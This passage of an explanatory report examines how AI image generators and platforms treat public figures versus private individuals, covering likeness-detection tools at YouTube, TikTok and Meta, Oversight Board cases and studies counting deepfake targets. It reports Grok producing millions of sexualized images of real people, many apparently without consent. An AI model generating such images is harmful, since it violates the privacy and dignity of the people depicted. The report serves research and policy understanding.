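The model may need fewer photos of politicians because they are more often alone in them. Cacee Cobb appeared in 706 training images but was alone in only six, and the model drew her badly. Human judges rated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their ratings agreed with the estimated threshold 82.5% of the time. The threshold is an average for a group, so it may not hold for a given person, and Verma and colleagues do not claim that it holds for other models.

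A later study, *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,269 people with English Wikipedia articles, from Shakira to people whose pages are rarely read. The researchers used two versions of Stable Diffusion XL and two of FLUX.1 to draw each person by name. Pictures of more famous people tended to look more like them, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model. For the least-read tenth, the researchers could not distinguish pictures made from real names from pictures made from invented ones. Results for the same person also varied by model. For example, Stable Diffusion XL drew the actress Casey Wilson fairly well, while FLUX.1 gave her a generic face.

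One method lets people check whether an image generator knows them by name, without uploading a photo. The user asks for several pictures using the same name. The faces look alike if the model knows the person and vary if it doesn't. The method is less well tested on people who aren't White, since 938 of the 1,269 people in the data are White.

Someone with few photos in the training data is fairly safe from a request that gives only her name, because the generator invents a face from whatever the name suggests about sex or ethnicity. A reference photo removes this protection by showing the generator her face, and a check for public figures will not recognize her in the photo because she is not well known. Such a check is therefore least useful to private individuals against requests that include a photo, which threaten them most.

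### Famous in which country?

Hoag and colleagues came closest to comparing refusals across countries. They divided their celebrities, characters and logos into a Western group, mainly from North America and Europe, and an Eastern group, mainly from East and Southeast Asia. On average, the generators refused prompts about the two groups at similar rates and drew recognizable versions of them about equally often. The generators refused prompts about the better-known names only 1.2 times as often as prompts about the lesser-known ones.

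This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about people, because only 46 of the 201 names belonged to celebrities and the published averages by region combine them with logos and superheroes. The researchers also used a small language model to choose the lesser-known names, so everyone on the list was famous enough for that model to name. The celebrity categories included actors, musicians, artists and entrepreneurs, but not politicians. None of the tests described here compares how often a generator refuses to depict politicians from different countries. A useful test would request the same compromising picture of the leaders of, say, Germany, Kenya and Peru, and then of mayors in those countries.

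There is better evidence of what can happen after a picture appears online. In *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, considered two AI-made images of nude women. One resembled a public figure from India and the other a public figure from the United States. Meta's rules protected both women because the company banned sexualized manipulated images of anyone.

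An Instagram user reported the Indian image as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it, then automatically closed the user's appeal. Meta removed the image only after the Board took the case. It later disabled the account that posted it, which shared only AI-made or manipulated pictures of Indian women.

The American image appeared in a Facebook group for AI creations, and Meta's system removed it automatically. Another user had already posted an identical picture, which Meta's specialists had judged to break the rules and added to a matching bank. The bank stores a hash of each picture, a string of data computed from it, and uses the hash to find copies. It does not match faces, so a new fake of the same woman would not count as a copy.

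The Board asked Meta why it had not also added the Indian image to a bank. Meta answered that media reports had shown the American image spreading, but that it had found no such reports about the Indian one. It then added the Indian image. The cases show that a famous woman can lose protection if the press coverage Meta relies on is missing, though two cases on different platforms cannot establish that Meta generally protects American celebrities better than Indian ones.

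The Board thought that relying on media reports would be worse for people outside the public eye, because journalists seldom report on fakes of them. Those people must either accept that the pictures will spread or search for every copy and report it. The Board urged Meta not to rely too heavily on media reports, and to treat signs that a sexual image is AI-made or altered as evidence that the person did not consent. It considered asking Meta to presume that all intimate images lack consent, but concluded that Meta would then remove too many legitimate pictures.

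Two years later the Board considered a case about a woman who was not a public figure. In September 2025 an Instagram user had posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-made, in which her underwear was briefly visible. Two people reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed their reports. One of the two, who described the woman as a friend, appealed to the Board. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* recounts that Meta then left the video up for adults, explaining that it had no indication she was "a real person" because she had not reported the video herself. If she had, Meta would have removed it. A film star would probably not have had this problem, since a reviewer could have recognized her. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended letting users name trusted friends or relatives who could report such material for them.

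### Between famous and private

Many people are neither celebrities nor unknown. A town councillor is a public figure to the people who vote for her, and a man who makes videos about restoring clocks is one to his 8,000 followers. Someone who witnesses a crime may be in the newspapers for a week without wanting the attention.

Google's old definition would exclude all three. The councillor and the clock restorer sought an audience but don't make their living on television or in films, and the witness did not seek one. AWS includes politicians and online creators, but only if they are widely known. A model that learned faces from captioned photos might recognize the councillor if enough news sites had published portraits of her. It would not recognize the witness if its training ended before the crime.

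Defining public figures as people who chose public life makes sense for deciding whom strangers may identify in a photo, because it does not let them identify the witness, but it makes less sense for deciding whom to protect from fakes. The witness did not choose publicity, so the definition leaves him unprotected. He has no agent or lawyer to complain for him, and anyone can copy the clear photos of his face that are now on news sites.

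OpenAI's opt-out still required someone to decide who counted as a public figure. Drawing the line by number of followers would not solve this either. Hawkins and colleagues found little-known Instagram users among the targets of fine-tuning. Strangers wanted pictures of these users, though a celebrity filter probably would not recognize them.

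## Who can register a face and be told about fakes?

People whom celebrity filters don't recognize can sometimes register their own faces. YouTube lets adults enrol, searches new videos for their faces and shows them the matches. TikTok has a similar tool for politicians and popular accounts, and Meta searches advertisements for the faces of public figures it chooses. All three companies search published content, so they can find a fake only after someone has posted it.

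### How YouTube's likeness detection works

YouTube calls its system likeness detection and describes it as experimental. A user enrols through YouTube Studio, the site's control panel for people who upload videos. According to YouTube's help page, she must be over 18, own or manage a channel, and agree to let the company use biometric technology to search for her likeness. She then supplies a government-issued ID and a short selfie video. YouTube may take up to five days to verify her.

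YouTube makes a creator's face template from their selfie video and from images of their face in videos they have uploaded. Someone with years of uploads therefore probably gets a better template than someone who opened a channel to enrol.

After a person enrolls, the software searches each new upload once for their face. YouTube compares this to Content ID, its older system for finding music and film clips that copyright owners have registered. The search does not cover videos that were already on the site (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). This is a serious gap for private individuals, who may think of enrolling only after someone tells them about a fake. The search will not find that fake, though it may find later ones.

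Matches go into a review queue, which the user can sort by a video's views or a channel's subscribers. For each video, she can ask YouTube to remove it as a breach of privacy, file a copyright request if it reuses her own footage, or archive it, which leaves it online. The queue also contains genuine footage, such as clips of her own videos that other channels have posted. YouTube won't remove genuine footage under its privacy rules. The software evidently finds a face more reliably than it tells whether the face is real, so the user has to pick out the fakes.

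The ID check also matters because, if anyone could enrol any face, a stalker could upload pictures of his former girlfriend and receive a list of new videos she appeared in.

When the user asks for a removal, YouTube's staff may compare the video with a screenshot from her selfie video. Under YouTube's privacy guidelines, they consider whether the video is synthetic and realistic, whether the uploader disclosed that it was AI-made, and whether viewers could identify her. They can refuse the request on grounds of parody, satire or public interest. They also consider whether the video shows a public figure in a sensitive situation, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product. The guidelines have no matching criterion for a private individual shown committing a crime, although an uploader could seldom defend such a fake as satire or as being in the public interest.

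Since August 2026 a match can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, an uploader can dispute a claim if the person consented, the video is parody or in the public interest, it wasn't altered or made with AI, or the person doesn't appear in it. The last ground would cover a mistaken face match. Labelling a video as AI-made or setting it to private is not a defence. An uploader who loses does not get a strike, the formal warning that can lead YouTube to close a channel.

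### From film stars to every adult

YouTube opened the tool in stages, starting with people who earn money from their faces. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the talent agency CAA and planned to test the technology with actors and top athletes early the next year. In April 2025 it named the first video makers to test it, including MrBeast, the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee and the physician Mikhail Varshavski, known as Doctor Mike. Rijo notes that accounts differ on whether their tests began in 2024 or early 2025.

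On 21 October 2025 YouTube began giving members of its Partner Program, through which it shares advertising income with creators, access to its likeness detection tool. MacRumors (2025) reported that the first to get access were those who "may have the most immediate use for the tool", and the rest were to follow by January 2026. The programme had more than 3 million members at the time, according to CNBC's *YouTube’s new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025). MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18* later put the number of eligible members at 4 million.

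In March 2026 YouTube started a pilot of its likeness detection tool for government officials, political candidates and journalists. It would not say who was taking part, even when reporters asked about President Trump, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*. In April it opened the tool to entertainers and their agencies, whether or not the entertainer had a channel, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026).

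In mid-May YouTube announced that it would open the tool to all adults over the following weeks. A spokesperson told The Verge that nobody had to meet any definition of a "creator" (Sato, 2026, *YouTube is expanding its AI deepfake detection tool to all adult users*). Someone who has never posted a video can now enrol much as MrBeast can, if YouTube offers the tool in their country. They have to open a channel first, though, which a film star with an agent does not have to do.

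In September, YouTube added voice matching to its likeness search to make matches more accurate, according to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026). On 4 December, it began offering a tool that finds AI imitations of a musician's singing, as announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026). The tool again went first to professionals, in this case musicians and their representatives.

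TikTok's likeness detection tool is open only to politicians and accounts with many followers, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). A teacher with 200 followers, for example, can't use it. TikTok tested the tool in July 2026, as Priyadarshini (2026) describes in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*, and announced a global launch on 20 November. Like YouTube, TikTok requires proof of identity, which an outside service checks, according to Kitson's *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (2026). TikTok presented the tool as a defence against disinformation before the 2027 elections in France, Italy and Greece, which explains why it began with politicians.

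### Why so few people ask for removal

YouTube has given figures for how many people may enrol, but they do not show how many have. Amjad Hanif, who runs its products for creators, told CNBC in December 2025 that few videos came down, because enrolled creators usually looked at a match and decided they were fine with it. In March he told Axios that most matches were "fairly benign or additive to their overall business".

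Agents and rights advocates gave CNBC another explanation, that creators were confused by the tool or didn't know about it. Both explanations may be partly right, and YouTube's public statements don't give enough information to tell how much each one accounts for. The genuine clips in the queue must also lower the share of matches that lead to a privacy complaint. Some creators may have given up on complaining. Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026) collected comments on YouTube's launch video in which several people said it was hard to get the company to act on takedown requests.

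Hanif's remarks are a poor guide to what private individuals would want. The people he described earn their living from an audience, so a fan's AI video may bring them viewers, while a nurse would gain nothing from appearing in one. His remarks also cover only the fakes that the software found. He gave CNBC no accuracy figures, and YouTube tells users on its help page to report missed fakes through the ordinary privacy complaint form.

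The tool is clearly useful to some people. Varshavski, who has more than 14 million subscribers, told CNBC that he used it to review dozens of AI-altered videos a week. Some fakes of him gave misleading medical advice. But the first deepfake he saw of himself promoted a "miracle" supplement on TikTok, which YouTube's software doesn't scan.

### Meta's search for celebrities in scam advertisements

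Meta uses face matching against "celeb-bait", advertisements in which scammers use a famous face to sell a fraudulent investment or product. It announced a trial in October 2024, three years after shutting down face recognition on Facebook under pressure from regulators and privacy campaigners. Reuters' *Facebook owner Meta restarts facial recognition tech in 'celeb-bait' crackdown* (2024) describes the process. When Meta suspects that an advertisement is a scam, its software compares the faces in it with the Facebook profile photos of enrolled public figures. If one matches and Meta concludes that the advertisement is a scam, Meta blocks it. According to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams*, a person sometimes examines the images instead.

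Meta enrolled about 50,000 public figures in the trial, notified them and let them opt out. The technology news site DIGIT reported that these were essentially people whose faces scammers had already used. This is a sensible way to choose, since celebrities don't need to know about the system to benefit from it, but it means that protection depends on whom scammers target and whom Meta enrolls.

The law limited where Meta could run the system. DIGIT reported that Meta planned to extend it worldwide that December, except where regulators had not cleared it, including the UK, the EU, South Korea and two US states. Meta brought it to the UK and the EU the following March. It then began using the technology in the EU, the UK and South Korea to find accounts that impersonate public figures, according to Social Media Today.

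Briefly's *Meta Expands Use of Facial ID to Combat 'Celeb-Bait' Scams* quotes a later Meta statement that the system protected nearly 500,000 public figures, about ten times as many as Meta had included in the trial. Meta said that in testing, face recognition more than doubled the volume of celeb-bait advertisements it detected and removed. This suggests Meta had been missing at least half of the advertisements it could have caught, but it doesn't show how many still get through.

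The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) reported that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission said that the tactics Meta had not properly assessed included AI-made content in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment. Meta can still contest the findings, which concern scam advertisements in general and don't measure its face matching.

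Meta's system protects even the people in its gallery from only a narrow range of harm. Meta describes it as a defence against scams and impostor accounts, not as a search for sexual or humiliating fakes. Viewers who might lose their savings benefit at least as much as the celebrities. The system would not catch an advertisement in which a village doctor appears to sell diet pills unless Meta had enrolled the doctor.

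### Paying someone to search

YouTube, TikTok and Meta each search only their own services. Someone who wants a wider search can hire a monitoring company. Loti and Vermillio, two of the better-known ones, look for unauthorized uses of a client's likeness across the internet and try to have them taken down. Vermillio also arranges licences for uses the client approves. CNBC describes their clients as creators, celebrities and media companies, who earn money from likenesses and can treat monitoring as a business expense. A private individual with a malicious former partner needs a search beyond YouTube too, but has no income from her face to pay for it. She would also have to trust the monitoring company with her likeness, as she would YouTube.

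### Who is still left out

YouTube does not let anyone under 18 enrol. A parent or guardian can complain on a child's behalf, as PPC Land notes, but must first find the video. When the tool opened to all adults, Sato pointed out that classmates had already made deepfakes of teenagers. The age limit excludes a group with an obvious need for the tool, though it also keeps children's face templates out of a company's gallery.

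Adults need an ID that YouTube accepts. According to YouTube's help page, verification fails if the name on the ID differs from the one on the user's Google payment profile. The page describes this as a problem for teams that share an account, but it could also affect someone who has changed her name. The page also states that the feature "isn't available in some countries" but doesn't list them. Someone who can't enrol can still file a privacy complaint, but she has to find the video herself.

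An adult who meets all these conditions must also have heard of the tool. If agents are right that professional creators were unaware of it, people who only watch YouTube are probably even less aware. Meta avoids this problem by enrolling people itself. But YouTube could not do the same for private individuals without collecting face templates from people who never asked for protection.

YouTube also searches videos, while image generators mostly make still pictures. It can't find a faked photo on a forum or a pornographic site, or one that pupils pass around in a group chat. For sexual pictures, the more useful tools look for copies of a particular image by its hash and need no face template.

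### The price of a larger gallery

To find the enrolled faces in a video, YouTube's software has to scan everyone else's as well. The company acknowledges that this includes children's faces. According to its help page, YouTube discards the data on faces that don't match as soon as the scan ends and stores nothing about those people.

YouTube relies on enrolled users' consent for this and claims a "legitimate interest" for everyone else. On that second ground, European data protection law allows a company to process personal data without consent when the person's interests do not outweigh the company's. The law is stricter about biometric data used to identify someone. Those stricter rules could therefore apply to the people YouTube scans and discards, depending on whether it identifies them.

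YouTube says its system can't recognize anyone who hasn't enrolled. That is true in the sense that the software has no name to attach to a passer-by in the background of a video. But it still has to analyse her face to establish that she is not in the gallery, and she stays anonymous only because of YouTube's decision about whose templates to put there. A company could later decide differently, or a government could require it to. Meta's trial shows that a platform can build a gallery from profile photos it already has.

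YouTube stores an enrolled user's selfie video, full legal name and face template together for up to three years after she last signed in. Each sign-in restarts that period, so if she signs in every week, YouTube keeps her data for as long as she stays enrolled. It deletes all three if she turns the feature off. Information from her ID goes into her Google payments profile, and she has to delete it there separately.

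The sharpest dispute has been over AI training. In December 2025, experts told CNBC that the sign-up form referred to Google's privacy policy, which allowed the company to train AI models on public content, including biometric information. Dan Neely, who runs Vermillio, warned that people who gave up control of their likeness "may never get it back". Luke Arrigoni, who runs Loti, objected that the form let Google link a person's name to their facial biometrics, which it could use to make a synthetic version of them. Neither would recommend the tool to clients. Both sell competing services, so their advice calls for caution, but they had read the policy correctly.

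YouTube replied that Google had never trained AI models on creators' biometric data, and that it used what people submitted only to verify them and run the tool. It promised to consider clearer wording but did not change the underlying policy. Its help page now has a separate, optional box for users who will let YouTube improve its detection models with their face and voice templates. YouTube also promises there that Google will not train its generative models on enrolment data without consent. This addresses the specific complaint, as long as the company keeps its promise, but not privacy advocates' wider worry, reported by Malwarebytes, that such tools make it seem normal to give biometric data to large technology companies.

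A larger gallery also creates problems for other people. A face in a video is more likely to match a stranger's template by accident. More people can file claims against uploads, and some of them will be politicians who dislike being mocked. YouTube makes exceptions for satire partly for that reason, but they only help if the reviewer applies them properly.

Varshavski has dozens of altered videos to check each week, so giving YouTube an ID and a face template may be worthwhile for him. It is much harder to justify for the dentist, who would have to hand over the same data in advance to guard against a fake that will probably never appear and, if it does, may well be a still picture on another site.

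## Who appears in the deepfakes that researchers have counted?

How much reason the dentist has to enrol depends partly on whom people make fakes of. Researchers have collected deepfakes and counted the people in them, with very different results. In one collection of pictures made by Grok, 6% showed a public figure. In a collection of videos from deepfake pornography sites, 99% of the people were actresses or musicians. The results differ mainly because researchers collected from different places, but also because they counted different things and defined fame differently. Nearly all of them studied sexualized pictures, so we can't infer much from their counts about other fakes, such as invented endorsements.

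### Grok at New Year 2026

In December 2025 xAI began letting X users reply to a photo and ask Grok to edit it, and Grok posted the result in the same public thread. According to the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who owns xAI and X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From that day to 8 January Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

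*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the research group AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that Grap made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. Bouchaud had Google's Gemini answer set questions about each image, such as whether it showed a person, how old the person looked and whether Gemini recognized a public figure. Gemini found a person in 94% of the images. In 53%, someone was in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Gemini recognized a public figure in 6% of the images and named more than 350 people, about a third of them political figures. The most frequent were Donald Trump, Musk and the footballers Cristiano Ronaldo, Lionel Messi, Diego Maradona and Pelé.

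Bouchaud concluded that the overwhelming majority of images probably showed ordinary users or niche influencers. The 6% share for public figures only partly supports this, because it covers all the images, including those of fully dressed people. Four of the six most frequent faces belong to footballers, and many of those pictures may have been harmless. *Grok Unleashed* gives no separate figure for public figures in minimal attire, but its percentages imply that recognized public figures appeared in about 1,200 images and people in minimal attire in about 10,600. Even if every recognized public figure had been in minimal attire, they would have made up only about 11% of those images.

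That limit covers only the people Gemini recognized. Gemini could easily have missed an actress who is famous in one country, or a streamer with 50,000 followers. It may also have mistaken ordinary people for celebrities. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found in early trials that a single Gemini model often did this. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand for clothing and apparent sex, but reports no such check for fame. Some of the remaining pictures may also show nobody real, since Grok can invent a person. The other 94% is therefore not the share of private individuals.

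The 6% is a better measure of what a check for public figures could have prevented. If xAI had used Gemini to block every public figure it recognized, the check would have stopped 6% of these images, including any harmless ones of footballers. At least 47% of the sample would have shown somebody in minimal attire and still passed the check.

Other groups estimated how many sexualized pictures Grok made, but not what share of them showed famous people. The New York Times used one AI model to detect women in 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, and another to classify whether the images were sexual. Reporters reviewed a selection by hand. The Times conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

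The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed about 65% as sexualized, which implies about three million over the 11 days. CCDH included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, which probably explains most of the gap. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, counted about 6,700 sexualized images an hour over one day. That is about 160,000 a day, similar to the average of 200,000 in the Times estimate.

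Famous women were among the targets. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) lists Taylor Swift, Selena Gomez, Nicki Minaj, Kamala Harris and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. Conger and colleagues found popular influencers, musicians and actresses, along with women who seemed to be everyday X users. These examples do not show how common famous targets were. AFP notes that CCDH also did not estimate how many of the images were made without the consent of the people in them.

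The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online abuse, studied requests instead of finished pictures. CIR's *Grok'd* covers 1,625 requests from a single hour on 7 January, and 1,168 (72%) concerned women and 457 concerned men. CIR classed 98% of the requests about women as sexualized, and 66% of those about men. Users more often wanted to ridicule the men, for example by making them "gross" or dressing them as terrorists. Women were the subject of about 79% of the sexualized requests, close to Bouchaud's 81%. CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, so the sample can't show how common abuse was on X. CIR did not count public figures.

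### Sorting Grok's targets by public role

The most detailed study of Grok's targets is Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026). *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* covers 19 February to 27 March, after xAI's January restrictions, so it doesn't describe the New Year wave. The researchers used ten accounts to open Grok's public replies page at random moments and save the latest conversations, usually about twenty at a time. They gathered just over two million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available in 50,041.

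The researchers, from Delft University of Technology, first used an open AI model, Qwen3.5, to classify the text and pictures in each conversation by whether the user had asked for a sexualized picture of a real person and whether Grok had complied. On 200 conversations that three people also labelled, the model missed very few real cases but raised many false alarms. It flagged 2,643 conversations. One person reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the conversations in which Grok made an image. The team used a single reviewer to limit how many people saw disturbing material. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so some of those may have been consensual.

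Qwen3.5 then labelled the people depicted, who numbered about 1,800 because some pictures showed more than one person. It classed 80.9% as feminine-presenting and the rest as masculine-presenting. By public role, it classed 25.1% as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities, 22.7% as private individuals, 6.2% as adult content creators, 5.3% as politicians and 16.7% as "other".

The share of public figures in these results depends on who counts as one. Celebrities and politicians make up 29%. Adding content creators raises the share to 54%, and adding adult content creators raises it to 61%. A celebrity filter would probably recognize few people in the last two groups.

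These labels are also unreliable. Two people independently labelled 200 of the targets and settled their disagreements, and Qwen3.5's role labels matched their final labels only 52% of the time. It mostly confused the categories "private individuals", "content creators" and "other" with one another. Fontana and colleagues consider 22.7% a conservative estimate, since some people in the other categories may be private individuals. But some of those labelled private may be creators, so the true share could also be lower.

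The two human labellers also had trouble judging people's public roles. Their agreement was 0.441 for public role, compared with 0.913 for gender presentation, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Even with the picture and some information from X profiles, they often disagreed about whether a woman was a private individual or made adult content for a living. An image generator that receives only her photo has less information than they did.

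The names that came up most often in the study were the singer Billie Eilish and the actress Sydney Sweeney, with 28 conversations each, followed by Trump with 20. Further down the list are Indian actors, a Korean pop artist, a Turkish media figure and political leaders from Saudi Arabia, Israel and North Korea. Users targeted famous people from many countries, but the study does not give each country's share of the targets. The list can't include private individuals, because Qwen3.5 named only public figures.

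The confirmed cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for 20% of the cases. If those nine preferred actresses, the celebrity share of the whole sample would be noticeably higher.

### Websites that specialize in celebrities

Celebrities dominate earlier counts. On MrDeepFakes, a website that closed in May 2025, members posted and commissioned pornographic videos with other people's faces added. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the site's public data in October and November 2023 for *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*. The site then hosted 42,986 videos with more than 1.5 billion total views. The researchers identified 3,803 people from the names attached to the videos.

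The 1,942 people who appeared most often accounted for over 95% of the videos. Researchers looked them up and found that 95.3% were women, 58% were actors and 30% were musicians, with some counted as both. Just over a third were American and 11% were Korean, many of them K-pop singers. Only 43 were political figures.

Much of this is because the site's rules allowed videos only of celebrities. A target was supposed to have more than 200,000 followers on TikTok, or more than 100,000 on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch. Even so, 271 of the 1,942 people (14%) had far fewer followers than required, and the researchers could find no online presence for 29 of them. Two members who specialized in Latin America posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters with few or no followers. In eight of 263 sampled paid requests, the buyer said the target was not a celebrity. One of these buyers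 wanted a video of a girl they liked. Another wanted one of their partner, and later thanked the maker for a video based on just a few photos.

The researchers checked only the people who appeared most often. The other 1,861 people shared the last 5% or so of the videos and may well have been less famous. Between 44% and 93% of all the people on MrDeepFakes met the site's thresholds, depending on how many of these 1,861 did. A count of videos doesn't show this uncertainty because each of the ten most popular targets appeared in 400 to 900 videos, while over 40% of targets appeared in only one.

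Hawkins and colleagues counted models that anyone could download to make pictures of a particular person. On Civitai, a website where people share add-ons for open image generators, they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. Of the 100 most downloaded, 46 depicted people from film and television, 25 musicians, 14 adult-content performers, 13 internet personalities and two groups. All but three of the 100 depicted a woman. In a separate set of 2,083 models of real people, from Civitai and another sharing site, Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

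Both sets were likely to contain mostly famous people. The first relied on uploaders' "Celebrity" tags, so it would miss a model of someone's former girlfriend unless the uploader had used that tag. The second left out Civitai models with fewer than 250 downloads, and few strangers would download a model of a woman they had never heard of. Download counts are also a poor guide to the number of pictures made, since one person can make thousands with a single model and another may never use it.

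Civitai also let users post bounties, which are paid requests for others to make something. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 that asked for depictions of a real person. Of these, 289 were for women and 31 for men, and actors were by far the largest group. Only 24 of the 323 were explicit, according to the site's labels for the example images.

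This count probably missed some ordinary people. The researchers used a language model to find bounties about real people, but it refused to process very explicit images, so they gave it only the title and description of bounties that included them. It could not detect a request that showed a photo of a woman without mentioning her in the text. Three requesters claimed to want pictures of themselves, and another said the woman in the example images was their wife. Civitai had no way for her to confirm that she agreed.

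### Where the 99% comes from

People discussing deepfakes often cite two figures from 2023, that 98% of deepfake videos are pornographic and that 99% of the people in the pornographic ones are women. Euronews (2023) attributes them to homesecurityheroes.com, a commercial website about preventing online identity fraud. The site's *2023 State of Deepfakes* (2023) describes an analysis of 95,820 videos, 85 channels and more than 100 websites linked to deepfakes.

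The analysts counted videos, mostly from places already known for deepfakes, so the figures don't cover privately shared material or still pictures, which are most of what image generators make. MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities, hosted almost 43,000 videos that autumn and may have supplied a large part of the total. The 99% figure is plausible for deepfake pornography sites, since Han and colleagues checked people on the largest one by hand and found 95.3%, but it is not an estimate for everyone whose likeness has been abused with AI.

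People often add that nearly all the women are entertainers. That claim goes back at least to a 2019 report by Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake detection. Vice reported that Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online and examined who appeared in 7,144 from five deepfake pornography sites and fewer than 500 from 14 YouTube channels. Ninety-nine percent of the people in the pornographic videos were actresses or musicians. According to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, women made up 100% of the subjects in the pornographic videos and 39% in the YouTube ones, a difference due mostly to the choice of website.

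Making a convincing fake also took more images in 2019 than it does now. IEEE Spectrum reported that most of the tools Deeptrace reviewed needed around 250 images of the target, which are much easier to find for an actress than for a dentist.

### Counting on a site and counting at the tool

People post pictures on public websites because they think strangers will want to see them, and strangers are more interested in famous people. Counting requests made to the tool, as was done for Grok, also includes pictures that only one person wanted. Cui and colleagues show how much this difference matters within a single community.

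Researchers collected posts from a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where people upload a photo of someone and ask others to make a sexual fake. In the 41 days from 27 January to 8 March 2026, they found 24,105 such fakes, of which 15,902 were images and 8,203 were videos. Two copies of Gemini, one checking the other, sorted the targets into celebrities and everyone else. This method was right for 88 of 100 hand-labelled images. The researchers counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity, so an influencer with 50,000 would be a celebrity here but not under the MrDeepFakes rules.

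The share of celebrities depended on what the researchers counted. Users of the board had shared links to 864 explicit models that each reproduced a specific person, and 98.6% of these depicted female celebrities. Celebrities were the subjects of 44% of the finished fakes and 25% of the 16,876 requests.

Nearly all the models are of celebrities because training one makes most sense if many people will use it. Few people want an ordinary person's face, and newer tools can copy one without training a model. The share of celebrities among finished fakes is between their shares among models and requests, probably because makers also post pictures that nobody requested. Makers answered 25% of requests for celebrities and 22% of other requests, so favoring celebrities when answering requests explains little of the difference between requests and finished fakes.

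The same celebrities also appear repeatedly. The researchers found 2,700 of them, and the top 50 accounted for 38% of the celebrity material. Ordinary people each appeared in only a few fakes. If they averaged two each, celebrities would be about 29% of the people depicted, although they appear in 44% of the fakes.

A small group of makers also strongly influenced these figures. About 61 accounts posted 21% of the fakes, and some of them set rules for requests. One accepted requests only for people the requester knew in real life and refused celebrities, which would raise the share of ordinary people.

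Cui and colleagues report that people who are not celebrities rose from 4.7% of targets in earlier studies to 55.8%. The 4.7% does not match the 14% that Han and colleagues found on MrDeepFakes. It seems to come from subtracting 95.3% from 100%, but Han and colleagues describe the 95.3% inconsistently. Their introduction gives it as the share of "women actors and musicians", and their detailed results give it as the share of women in any occupation. The comparison would be weak even with the right number, because the 2023 website banned fakes of ordinary people and the 2026 forum allowed them. A shift is plausible, since tools that work from one photo have made ordinary people much easier to target. To measure it, researchers would need to count targets in the same place at two different times.

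The table leaves out the New York Times and CCDH estimates, which do not sort targets by fame.

| Source | What it counted | Share of public figures | Share of women | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 Grok images | 6% | 81% of people in minimal attire | Gemini misses lesser-known people |
| CIR | 1,625 requests to Grok | Not counted | 72% | Analysts searched by keyword |
| Fontana and colleagues | About 1,800 people in sexualized Grok pictures | 29% to 61%, depending on definition | 81% | Role labels were right 52% of the time |
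| Cui and colleagues | 24,105 fakes on 4chan | 44% | Not reported | Some makers refused celebrities |
| Cui and colleagues | 16,876 requests on 4chan | 25% | Not reported | Some makers refused celebrities |
| Han and colleagues | 1,942 people on MrDeepFakes | 86% | 95% | Site rules allowed only celebrities |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 2,083 downloadable models | Not counted | 96% | Left out models with few downloads |
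| Ghosh and colleagues | 323 paid requests on Civitai | Mostly actors | 89% | Could miss people shown but not mentioned |
| Home Security Heroes | 95,820 videos | Usually quoted as "mostly entertainers" | 99% | Covered places known for deepfakes |
| Deeptrace, as reported by Vice and IEEE Spectrum | 7,144 pornographic videos | 99% | 100% | Only five pornography sites |

Women are the main targets in all of these counts, but their share is lower on Grok than on the other sites. On X, users often altered pictures of men as a joke or an insult in front of an audience, and such pictures are less useful on a pornography site. Trump and Musk are both among the most frequent names in the Delft study.

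Private individuals are probably undercounted even in the studies of Grok and 4chan, because researchers can collect only public posts. X's January restrictions on Grok did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where Conger and colleagues report that users could still generate sexual content in private. A man who makes a sexual picture of a colleague has good reason to make it there or on his own computer, and may show it only to a few friends. Researchers can learn about some of these cases only by asking people whether it has happened to them.

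## Who reports having been the target of a sexual deepfake?

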